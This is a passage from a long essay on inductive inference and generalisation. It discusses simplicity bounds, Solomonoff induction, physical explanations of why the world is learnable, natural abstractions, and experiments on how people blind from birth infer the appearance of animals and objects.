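where *R̂*(*h*) is the share of mistakes that *h* makes on the *n* training examples, *R*(*h*) is the share it will make on new ones, and *K*ₚ(*h*) is its description length in bits. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe will have an error rate on new examples at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. For one that takes 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, which is almost no guarantee at all. The bound assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it supports inferences to new robins much better than inferences to concepts absent from the source.

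Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether neural networks favour simple patterns even in data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. A bound of this kind accounted for most of the networks' success on new rows, although the "pictures" had no spatial structure. They also devised a small language for generating sequences of numbers and measured the complexity of a sequence by the shortest expression that produces it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to less complex sequences, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained models with random weights also favoured simplicity. This is the most relevant finding for No Free Lunch, because a bias that exists before training can't have come from the data.

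Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why it should stay low. If the only answer is that simple hypotheses have done well so far, Ebtekar and colleagues' argument about past problems applies. Goldblum and colleagues have a good explanation of why networks succeed on the data we have, but they haven't solved Hume's problem of induction.

### Whether language models choose the simplest explanation

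A model may give higher probability to simple sequences and still fail to find the simplest explanation when asked for one. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested this with small invented worlds. Each problem describes a tree of made-up kinds of creature, such as "wumpus", and leaves out some facts. It then lists observations, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain them.

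They illustrate their scoring with real animals. The best explanation for one set of observations has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model might replace the third with two hypotheses, that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are mammals, and add an unnecessary one, that all cats are hairy. These five hypotheses also explain all the observations. But proofs of the observations use each of the three best hypotheses three times, and each of the five only twice on average, so the five-hypothesis answer scores two thirds.

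The difference affects what a learner expects of things she has never observed. If she believes that all rodents are mammals and all mammals are hairy, she will expect a hamster to be hairy before she sees one. Separate beliefs about rats and squirrels give her no expectation about hamsters.

On the easiest problems, with a single missing hypothesis and the shallowest tree, all the models found the best explanation more than 80 per cent of the time. With several missing hypotheses, adding one level to the tree cut accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3 to 3.5. Two stronger OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.4, often explained nearly all the observations in shallow trees, but they found the simplest explanation notably less often, and their success at this fell faster as the trees grew. Models sometimes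 reversed a hypothesis (all mammals are cats, instead of all cats are mammals) or offered an observation as its own explanation. Eight worked examples from trees of the same depth helped somewhat with the deeper trees, but examples from the shallowest trees made little difference.

Each setting had only a hundred problems, and later models may do better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model that explains its data has found the general rule behind them. It would need that rule to generalise to a withheld concept.

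### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a learner that prefers short programs and rules out no pattern that a computer can produce. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Rathmanner and Hutter think Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

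Suppose we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, then run it on a computer that can run any program. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. A program *L* bits long has probability 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves its weight. After seeing *x*, the learner assigns probability *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit being 1. If *x* is a long run of alternating 0s and 1s, the program "write 01 for ever" fits it, and so does a program that writes the same run and then switches to all 1s. The second program must also specify when to switch. If that takes ten more bits, its weight is about a thousandth of the first's.

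The main guarantee concerns the learner's total loss. Every time a bit arrives, the learner loses log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability it had given to that bit. A bit it was sure of costs nothing, and a bit it thought as likely as not costs 1. Then for any data *x*, however long,

*L*(*M*, *x*) − *L*(ν, *x*) ≤ log₂(1/*w*).

*L*(*M*, *x*) is the Solomonoff learner's total loss on *x*, *L*(ν, *x*) is the total loss of any predictor ν that a program can describe, and *w* is the weight of that program. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves the bound in two lines, using only the fact that *M* is a weighted sum over all such predictors. One term of the sum is *w*ν(*x*), where ν(*x*) is the probability that ν assigns to *x*, so *M*(*x*) is at least *w*ν(*x*). Taking logarithms gives the bound.

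Suppose a 100-bit program predicts the data perfectly. The program's loss is zero, so the learner's total loss can never exceed 100 bits, however long the data continue. The learner loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. The learner could make all hundred errors on the first hundred bits about a new subject, where accuracy matters most to anyone interested in unobserved concepts. The bound also covers only data the learner receives. If a stranger's birthday never appears in the data, being certain of the wrong date adds nothing to the learner's errors. Two Solomonoff learners that use different programming languages could disagree about the date for ever, and both would satisfy the bound.

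A Solomonoff learner that reads the arithmetic books from which a teacher has removed the number twelve does best to predict that twelve will stay absent. It may still have the concept, because the shortest program for these books might be one that generates ordinary arithmetic and then deletes every twelve. Such a program would contain the number even though its output never does. By contrast, including the stranger's birthday would not make any program shorter. This is only a plausibility argument, since no general method can find the shortest program for given data. But it gives a reason why a learner that only predicts data might acquire some concepts withheld from those data.

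### From simplicity to accessibility

Mathematicians usually answer Pruss's worry about the choice of language with the invariance theorem. A program in one language will run on a machine built for another if we add an interpreter, so changing languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of the interpreter. That length stays fixed as the data grow, so the change matters less per bit. Sterkenburg objects that if we fix the data first and choose the language afterwards, we can make the difference as large as we like. For the three observations of the unknown rule, we could choose a language in which the odd cubic rule is shorter than "every number gives itself".

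Ebtekar and colleagues propose to stop looking for an absolute notion of simplicity, an idea they take from Gerhard Schurz. Hans Reichenbach had conceded that nobody can show that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it will succeed if any method does. Schurz developed this approach in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His learner records how well each prediction method available to her has done, and gives more weight to the successful ones. The same mathematics that bounds Solomonoff's learner applies here. If she starts with a thousand equally weighted methods, her total loss will exceed that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whatever happens.

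This guarantee doesn't assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids Hume's circle. Schurz adds that ordinary induction has the best record so far, which gives us a reason to keep using it. But the guarantee only covers how well the learner does compared with the methods she can use, so if they all fail, she will too. And if the answer to a question is never revealed, no method can build up a record on it.

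What we can reach depends on what we already have. Ebtekar and colleagues call this our "information vantage point", and they give Solomonoff's learner access to it. Let *q* be everything the learner can look up, and let *M*^*q* be a Solomonoff learner whose programs can consult *q*. Let *p* be the complete contents of a rival predictor, including any data stored in it, and let μₚ stand for the predictions it makes. Then

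*L*(*M*^*q*, *x*) − *L*(μₚ, *x*) ≤ *MI*^*q*(*p* : *x*),

apart from a constant that depends only on the computer. *MI*^*q*(*p* : *x*) is roughly the number of bits by which the description of *x* gets shorter if we have *p* as well as *q*. So a rival can do much better only if it already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. A program with next year's sports results written into it would win, but nobody can write it this year. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even with the help of random numbers.

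Their proposal gives a reason to treat the two rules in the nineteen-number example differently. We can easily write a program that settles on "every number gives itself" after a single observation, but to write one that settles on the odd cubic rule, we first need all three observations, or we have to build their equivalent into the program.

They also consider how much a learner with the information available in 1960 could have worked out about the present. It could not have predicted chaotic trends in art and politics, or what later telescopes would see. But they suggest that, with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They leave open how much of that design is a historical accident. This division resembles Roger's between what an AI could rediscover and what it could not. It also suggests how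 to judge an attempt to withhold a concept by removing its name and examples. If a few bits are enough to specify the concept from what is left, a learner with enough time to think could still work it out.

### Sterkenburg's objections

Sterkenburg doubts that we can learn much about real learners from Solomonoff induction. He starts from an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. That sequence is a computable pattern, so no predictor we can run will learn every computable pattern. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's learner, but only because no computer can run it.

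Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that it can serve as a gold standard, which practical methods approach as they use more computation. Sterkenburg answers that any method we can run lacks the universal reliability that made the standard attractive. He adds that any method counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable universal machine, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff does not rule out any learning method.

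He also questions whether the loss bound depends on simplicity. Its proof used only the fact that every rival has some weight above zero. The bound would still hold if we gave long programs more weight than some short ones, although the constants would change, so it is not an argument for Occam's razor.

These objections seem right about the mathematics. Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer the worry about languages by letting *q* include whatever languages the learner has. But *q* then supplies much of the bias, so learners with different histories will have different expectations about a concept neither has observed. Ebtekar and colleagues also admit that their learner can't be run and that they can't be sure it will predict accurately. They claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better.

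Whether actual networks resemble such a learner is an empirical question. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that a network with random weights was far more likely to compute functions that a common compression method can shorten. Sterkenburg finds this interesting and possibly significant, but he sees no reason to treat the bias of one kind of network as a stand-in for a universal bias. He would rather ask in which situations that bias works well and in which it fails. Anyone who wants to know what a particular system will infer about a concept it has never observed has to ask the same question.

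### How much a few observations can reveal

No learner can extract more information from data than the data contain, however good its prior. Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity and the falling apple comes from his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which is about how high this limit might be. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries about one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. Physicists come to suspect that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, though a rival theory is that it is the state of a kind of computer program. Ten years later a second picture arrives and refutes the rival theory. The physicists have to make major revisions to their theory of how the objects move after the third picture, but by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what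 they will see.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He agrees that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated. But twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally probable ones, and a single webcam picture may contain millions of bits. However, the scientists in his story have decades to think and all of human mathematics to draw on. Their success is fictional, so it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it.

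A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits are irrelevant. Once twenty frames have shown that an apple accelerates steadily, the next two thousand add almost nothing. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to a viewer who doesn't know about the Earth. They do attract each other, but at half a metre the force between two 100-gram apples is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A viewer could explain the fall more simply by assuming that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The reply also includes pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both were made by computer graphics programs that contained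 no law of gravity.

A commenter objected that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when we write both as equations, so a superintelligence might consider it early. The physicist answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. They disagreed about which description language to use, and no one could settle that from a few frames of an apple. A learner that considered general relativity so early would do so mostly because of its prior.

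*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the term "maximum inference" for the most that anyone could conclude from given data. If a man says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can tell from this whether the third is a brother or a sister. The essay argues that real learners will usually fall well short of the maximum, because they also have to do the computation. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through two hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the universe will last. Cryptography also relies on some computations being impractical. An encrypted page in a training set could fully describe a withheld concept, but a model without the key would have no practical way to read it.

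## Physical arguments that the world is easy to learn

Goldblum and colleagues showed that the data people collect for learners are far from random. Physics may help to explain why. People on forums usually say it is because we live in a low-entropy world, but they use this phrase for three claims, each of which can be true without the others. They may mean that the universe began in an extremely ordered state, that its laws are simple, or that the data learners get from it are compressible.

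### Order, simple laws and compressible data

A gas that has spread evenly through its container has high entropy but is easy to describe. For example, a litre of air in a sealed flask at equilibrium has the highest entropy possible for its energy and volume, yet an observer with a thermometer and a pressure gauge can predict what any other ordinary instrument in the flask will read. But a list of the positions of all its molecules, about 2.5 × 10²² of them, would be almost incompressible. So whether data from the flask are compressible depends on what the observer measures.

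More order doesn't always make things easier to describe. Milk just poured into coffee has lower entropy than the mixture a minute later, but its swirls take much longer to describe than an even brown. Simple laws and an ordered early universe don't guarantee short descriptions either. A lump of uranium obeys simple laws, but as far as anyone knows, the exact times at which it makes a Geiger counter click are as random as coin tosses.

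In *The philosophy of learning*, Adriaans connects entropy with compression more closely than these examples allow. He defines learning as compressing data, and argues that learnable data necessarily come from systems with fairly low entropy, such as living things, which use outside energy to stay ordered. He concludes that any universe in which we can compute must be "cooperative", meaning that it produces data that are easy to compress. The flask is a counterexample to his claim about where learnable data come from. Adriaans makes an exception for encrypted text and the digits of π, which have short descriptions that no general method can find. He thinks such data are rare in nature, but adds that we wouldn't notice them if they occurred. If so, our seldom finding them is weak evidence that they are rare.

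Entropy and compressibility are more closely connected if we look at every microscopic detail. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an argument by the physicist Charles Bennett about two computer memories, one holding the first trillion digits of π and the other a trillion random digits. Someone who has found the short program for π can use the first memory to do physical work, but not the second. Bennett concluded that the entropy of an individual state should be its Kolmogorov complexity. By this definition, low-entropy states are compressible, but the description has to cover the whole state, and no learner sees every molecule.

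### Locality, symmetry and low order

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, offer a more detailed argument from the laws of physics. A million grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can form 256^1,000,000 different pictures. A table giving the probability that each picture shows a cat would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can recognise cats quite well. Lin and colleagues argue that this is possible because physical processes produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable datasets, and neural networks are good at representing much the same fraction.

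They describe data by the negative logarithm of its probability,

*H*(*x*) = −ln *p*(*x*|*y*) = *h* + Σ *h*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + …

Here *y* is a category, such as "cat", and *x*ᵢ is one of the variables in the data, such as the brightness of a pixel. Physicists call *H* the Hamiltonian, and in physics it gives the energy of a system. A network that can compute *H* for every category needs just one more standard layer to work out which category is most probable.

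A system of 100 switches, each on (1) or off (0), shows how much physics can simplify *H*. An arbitrary function of the switches needs a separate value for each of their 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) settings. If only single switches and pairs of switches matter, it needs 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 coefficients, plus the constant *h*. If the switches are in a row and only neighbours interact, the number of coefficients falls to 100 + 99 = 199. If all switches also share one coefficient and all neighbouring pairs share another, two coefficients are enough.

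Each of these reductions has a counterpart in physics. Things directly affect only what is next to them (locality), and the same laws hold in different places (symmetry). Physicists' Hamiltonians are also usually of low order, with no term multiplying more than four variables. The Standard Model of particle physics is of order four. One reason for low order is that higher-order terms tend to become negligible when we observe a system only at a large scale. Another is that the sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, which gives an *H* of order two. Even if groups of four switches could interact, about 4.1 million coefficients would be enough.

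Networks can compute such functions with few neurons because they need few neurons to multiply. A neuron's response to its input follows a curve, and near any bend the curve is approximately a parabola. Since (*u* + *v*)² − (*u* − *v*)² = 4*uv*, four neurons together can multiply two numbers as accurately as we like. Lin and colleagues also prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ neurons to multiply 100 numbers, whereas a deep network can multiply them in pairs with a few hundred. They think depth helps with real data because natural processes also generate data in stages. For example, about ten cosmological numbers determine the probabilities of the trillion measurements made by the Planck satellite, through a series of simpler steps. An ideal learner can undo such a series one step at a time without losing any information that noise hadn't already destroyed.

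If a learner knows that only single switches and pairs matter, she can learn every coefficient from 5,051 well-chosen settings and then calculate *H* for all 2¹⁰⁰, nearly all of which nobody will ever see. She can handle new combinations of three or more features if she has seen each pair together. But suppose one switch stands for "horse" and another for "striped", and she has never seen both on. Even knowing that *H* has low order, she can't work out that pair's coefficient from what she has observed. She has to assume that the pair resembles others she has seen, for instance that stripes go with horses much as they go with tigers. If she has never seen a switch on, she knows none of its coefficients and is in the position of a learner who lacks a primitive concept.

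Lin and colleagues consider whether a network of reasonable size can represent a function, but not how quickly training would find it. They also warn that data from a simple Hamiltonian usually become complicated when some of the variables are discarded. This is a serious limitation because learners observe only a small part of what affects them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) adds that low order is not what matters most. A network that receives pixels has to find functions that pick out things as large as dogs, and it apparently does so by detecting robust statistical correlations. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, keeps locality as one of its two main principles, along with compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts. But locality can't be the whole explanation, because Goldblum and colleagues found that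 networks designed for photographs also learned from tables with no spatial structure.

### Why a learner can trust its records

The ordered beginning of the universe also matters to learners because it makes records possible. A footprint on a beach is evidence that someone walked there only if the sand was smooth beforehand. If the grains had been jostling at random for ever, the same shape could have arisen by chance.

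Memories need a blank surface too, and Ebtekar and colleagues explain why with a small model. Let *m* be the state of a memory and *e* the state of its environment. To measure the environment, we would like to copy *e* into the memory whatever the memory held before:

(*m*, *e*) → (*e*, *e*).

If *m* and *e* are one bit each, four possible starting states lead to only two final states. This would lower the total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids in an isolated system. The law does allow

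(0, *e*) → (*e*, *e*),

in which the memory starts blank and two starting states lead to two final ones. But to blank a used memory we have to move its disorder into something else that has low entropy. As far as physicists know, all our supplies of low entropy go back to the early universe. Adriaans was therefore right that learning depends on low entropy, but it is the learner that needs it. The air in the flask can be at equilibrium, and the observer with the thermometer can't.

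This raises the problem of Boltzmann brains, named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the physicist who explained entropy statistically. If a universe stays at equilibrium for long enough, its particles will occasionally come together by chance to form an observer who has false memories of an orderly past and dissolves a moment later. In some cosmological models, such observers vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Anyone who accepts such a model should apparently conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, and that the observations supporting the model never happened. Some physicists reject these models for this reason.

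Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the problem is a case of No Free Lunch, not a result of cosmology, and would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Suppose a learner knows the laws of physics but gives every possible state of the universe the same probability. She then expects the universe to be in heat death, the state in which everything has reached equilibrium, and because of the second law she expects the same at all later times. Letting her choose the laws herself wouldn't help if entropy still couldn't decrease, because she couldn't rely on anything being blank.

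They then give her one gigabyte of memory that she knows to be mostly zeros. This lets her make some measurements, but her beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte away from heat death, which is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin of entropy. At room temperature, that much order could provide enough work to lift a mosquito by about a thousandth of a millimetre. She could never become confident that anything as orderly as the Sun exists, because her prior always favours the smallest amount of structure that fits her measurements.

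Ebtekar and colleagues describe a different prior, proposed by David Wolpert, Carlo Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst. It assumes some large-scale facts about the Big Bang and the present day, and leaves the history in between as uncertain as possible. Ebtekar and colleagues object that nobody can observe the Big Bang directly, and would rather start from a preference for short programs. Specifying when an orderly pattern ends takes extra bits, so a learner with this preference will trust her memories even if she believes the universe is full of Boltzmann brains.

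Their objection seems right. Learners can exist only because the universe began in an ordered state, but they know about that state only from telescopes and reasoning, so it can't justify their reasoning in the first place. The ordered state also contributes little to forming new concepts. Someone who finds a three-toed footprint as long as her arm can form the concept of an animal nobody has seen. The ordered past explains why the print exists, but she learned from animals she already knew that feet leave prints.

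### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, argues that different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how information travels. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he divides this "natural abstraction hypothesis" into three claims: that the physical world has a class of abstractions that many different kinds of mind will converge on, that these are mostly the abstractions people already use, and that they come mostly from information that is still relevant far from its source. An abstraction here is a short summary useful for prediction. For example, a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

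The mathematical part of his case is *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each child has a one in a hundred chance of passing it on wrongly. The probability that it is correct after *n* children is ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ), which is about 91 per cent after ten children, 57 per cent after a hundred, and almost exactly 50 per cent after five hundred. Small errors at every step eventually destroy nearly all the information in a message, but if the children reliably preserve its length, the last child can still tell how long it was.

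In general, let *M*₀ be the original message and *M*ₙ the version after *n* steps, where each version depends only on the one before. The mutual information between *M*₀ and *M*ₙ is the number of bits that *M*ₙ reveals about *M*₀. It can never increase from one step to the next and can never fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth shows that a step loses nothing at all only if some feature of the message is certain to stay the same,

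*f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) = *f*ₙ₊₁(*M*ₙ₊₁),

and that feature carries all the information about *M*₀. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the condition exactly for messages with finitely many possible values. A step loses nothing if and only if any two successive messages that can occur together give the same probabilities for *M*₀.

The air in the flask works like this if we treat its state at each moment as a message to the next. Collisions between molecules quickly scramble the details, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, and these determine the pressure and temperature. Even someone who only wants to predict where one particular molecule will be in an hour can't do noticeably better than to use these few numbers, unless she can measure the molecules with extreme precision.

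Information can survive across many copies even if every copy is imperfect. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in each cut. The errors build up from copy to copy, but the average length of a generation changes less and less as the number of pieces doubles. In the long run, the average is as good an estimate of the original length as one direct measurement.

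A commenter on the theorem calls the mathematics "pretty tautological". In his summary, a learner needs to keep only the probabilities that *M*ₙ gives for *M*₀, and information can't go on being lost for ever. The theorem gives no method for finding quantities like temperature in an unfamiliar system. He also points out that it concerns what many distant things reveal about one source, while the hypothesis needs a summary of one thing that is useful for predicting many others. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to everyday concepts like the colour of a chair, because it is about the infinite limit and the colour lasts for decades but not for ever.

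Wentworth acknowledges that his mathematics doesn't yet deal with agents. He also notes that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting everything inside itself, so perfect performance doesn't require natural abstractions. He still expects these abstractions to appear, because training and evolution favour solutions that still work after small changes. A later section describes experiments that test whether separately trained models form similar concepts.

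Wentworth's best everyday evidence is how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting black-and-white images of a million pixels into apples and non-apples. A baby who had to choose among them by elimination would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, but babies need only one or two. Wentworth suggests that they already have the category from the world around them and only need to learn its label. This doesn't show that the category comes from physics rather than from an innate sense of similarity, as Quine proposed. The baby has also seen the apple, so the example doesn't show that learners generalise to concepts they have never observed. But if Wentworth is right, removing a concept's name from a learner's data would do little to prevent it from learning the concept when it can still observe the things the concept summarises.

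The theorem gives no such support for concepts whose effects never reach the learner. It implies that most information about any small part of the world disappears before it gets far. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, gave the example of a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction. Wentworth replied that the episode is then a natural abstraction only in the path of the beam. A learner on the other side of the house cannot reconstruct it.

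### Whether regularity depends on the observer

Soto, in *Why does generalization work?*, accepts Lin and colleagues' account of why large-scale variables are regular, but asks why physics is like that. His first answer is anthropic selection, the principle that observers can find themselves only in a world where observers can exist. People are large-scale patterns too, so a world without such patterns would contain no people to observe it.

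The fact that observers need a regular world explains only some of the regularity we find. We can exist today if the world has been regular until now, so our existence doesn't show that it will be regular tomorrow. We also find more regularity than we need, since human life would presumably have been possible even if distant galaxies had obeyed no laws. And if we assumed only as much order as an observer needs, we would face the problem of Boltzmann brains again, because a brief fluctuation is enough to produce an observer.

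Soto then questions whether the regularity belongs to the world at all. A variable such as pressure groups the possible arrangements of molecules, and we find that grouping natural because it helps us predict other things we care about, such as whether a person in the room will survive. We can track pressure, which can kill us, but not the exact position of one electron, which almost never matters to us. Soto thinks pressure matters to us and we can track it for the same reason, which is that we are ourselves patterns in the same "language" as pressure. He suggests that a universe that looks random to us might be full of equally complex patterns in another language, including observers who find their own world orderly. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises a similar objection to Wentworth's hypothesis.

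One commenter replies that unnatural groupings take more energy to recognise. We see light with wavelengths between roughly 600 and 800 nanometres as reddish, so a rough average is enough to recognise it. If "red" instead meant a scattered set such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres, an eye would have to measure each wavelength precisely. Precision takes extra bits, and erasing a bit at room temperature requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit). The commenter also questions why 505 and 780 would look adjacent to another creature, as someone might object. This is a good reply for creatures made of the same matter as us, but it less clearly applies to Soto's imagined observers, whose bodies would also be patterns in the other language.

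Another commenter asks for a worked example of a universe that contains two such sets of patterns but isn't just two separate worlds side by side. Soto agrees that this is the right next question, but he doubts anyone can give such an example, because the patterns he describes are truly independent. Without one, his suggestion remains a possibility that nobody has shown in detail to be coherent.

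Another reply is that some categories seem objectively better than others because they match clusters that anyone can measure. If we record many properties of many animals, the animals form dense groups with gaps between them, and a program can find these groups without being told any names. Soto answers that someone must first choose which properties to record, and that people choose the kind they already notice. The commenter concedes that his reply assumes an objective way of choosing properties and assigning probabilities. This is Goodman's problem again, since emeralds would cluster just as tightly if we recorded whether they were grue.

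Soto's objection therefore refutes the claim that physics alone determines which concepts every possible learner must form. It matters less for learners that share a starting point. People can't see infrared light, but they inferred that it exists and built cameras that detect it, so a difference in senses needn't lead to a lasting difference in concepts. A language model starts even closer to us, because people chose the variables in nearly all the text it learns from.

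## Experiments on people inferring what they have never perceived

People blind from birth have to learn about every colour as indirectly as sighted people learned about infrared light. John Locke thought a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that "yellow" describes how they feel. Experiments don't support him. Blind adults know which colours are alike, and the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, understood that only the eyes can detect colour. But Kelli had heard people talk about colours. Blind people's answers about things nobody has described to them are more direct evidence on whether learners generalise.

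### How animals look

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. The blind participants and the sighted laboratory group received cards with animal names in Braille or print. They ordered the animals by size and height, and sorted thirty of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the blind participants remembered what sighted people had told them, for instance that elephants are grey, or worked out the answer from the kind of animal, for instance that a robin has feathers and wings because it is a bird.

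Inference from an animal's kind explains the blind participants' sortings better than remembered descriptions do. If they had relied on descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted participants most about colour, which was much the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants described each colour pile in a word or two and largely chose the same words, while their descriptions of the shape piles were long and varied from person to person. But the two groups' sortings had a correlation of 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Inference from kinds fits this pattern better because someone who hears that an ostrich is a bird can infer a good deal about its shape and skin but very little about its colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

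The blind participants also made the mistakes we would expect from people who reason in this way. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 45 per cent said the same of rhinos. This is a sensible guess about a land mammal, but it is wrong, and almost every sighted participant chose skin. The same reasoning led more blind than sighted participants to the right answer about sharks. About 55 per cent of blind participants said that sharks have scales, as other fish do, compared with 20 per cent of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. In another task, participants chose which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape from the other two. Most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long legs and necks.

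Knowing an animal's kind is less helpful for inferring how it differs from others of that kind. Blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

These results have other possible explanations. Locke suggested that a blind person could learn a new statue's shape from a description but not its colour, because she has felt shapes and never experienced colours. If he was right, "polar bears are white" gives her only a link between words. Kim and colleagues admit that their results can't fully rule this out. People may also mention the colours of animals less often than they could, although Kim and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019)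 that blind people could pick up some of this knowledge from which words tend to occur together. They would still be learning from regularities, but in language, and they wouldn't need any beliefs about what birds or mammals are like.

### What a learner can infer and what someone has to tell her

A later experiment tested separately what people know about an object's colour and about how much that colour varies. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged whether two objects of the same type were likely to be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while almost all the sighted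 participants did. But the two groups made similar judgements about pairs of objects. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, but that two books might well differ.

Blind participants could have heard what colour strawberries and stop signs are, so the experimenters also asked participants to imagine objects that don't exist, from an undocumented civilisation on a remote island. Its people used green gems called "Enlys" for power, and sprayed odourless chemicals around their homes with yellow devices called "Kanpas". After hearing about one such object, participants judged how likely the next of its type was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants again expected the colours to match for natural objects and for manufactured objects whose colour had a purpose. They thought a match was less likely for manufactured objects whose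 colour had no purpose. The blind participants couldn't have learned the colours of these invented objects before the experiment, so they must have used more general beliefs about why things have the colours they do.

Many participants could state such beliefs. When asked why natural objects have their colours, about a third of each group mentioned a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. These reasons explain why every stop sign should be the same colour, but not which colour, since a country could paint its stop signs orange. A blind person therefore has to learn the colour from someone else.

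Reasoning about causes can also produce a convincing wrong answer. *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as sighted people* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that quite a few blind participants said polar bears are black, to absorb heat. Warmth and camouflage are both useful to an Arctic animal, and it is hard to know which mattered more for the bear's color without seeing a polar bear or asking someone.

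The figure for bananas may not hold for all blind people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment, by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But they didn't use colour when they sorted these foods into groups. A blind person seems able to remember a colour fact without connecting it to much else she knows.

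In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours different objects have, which people are less likely to have heard anyone say. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Having many colours helps the first object in each pair do its job, but is irrelevant or distracting in the second. Both groups estimated more colours for the first object, by about the same amount. Their estimates also correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be to each object (0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted ones).

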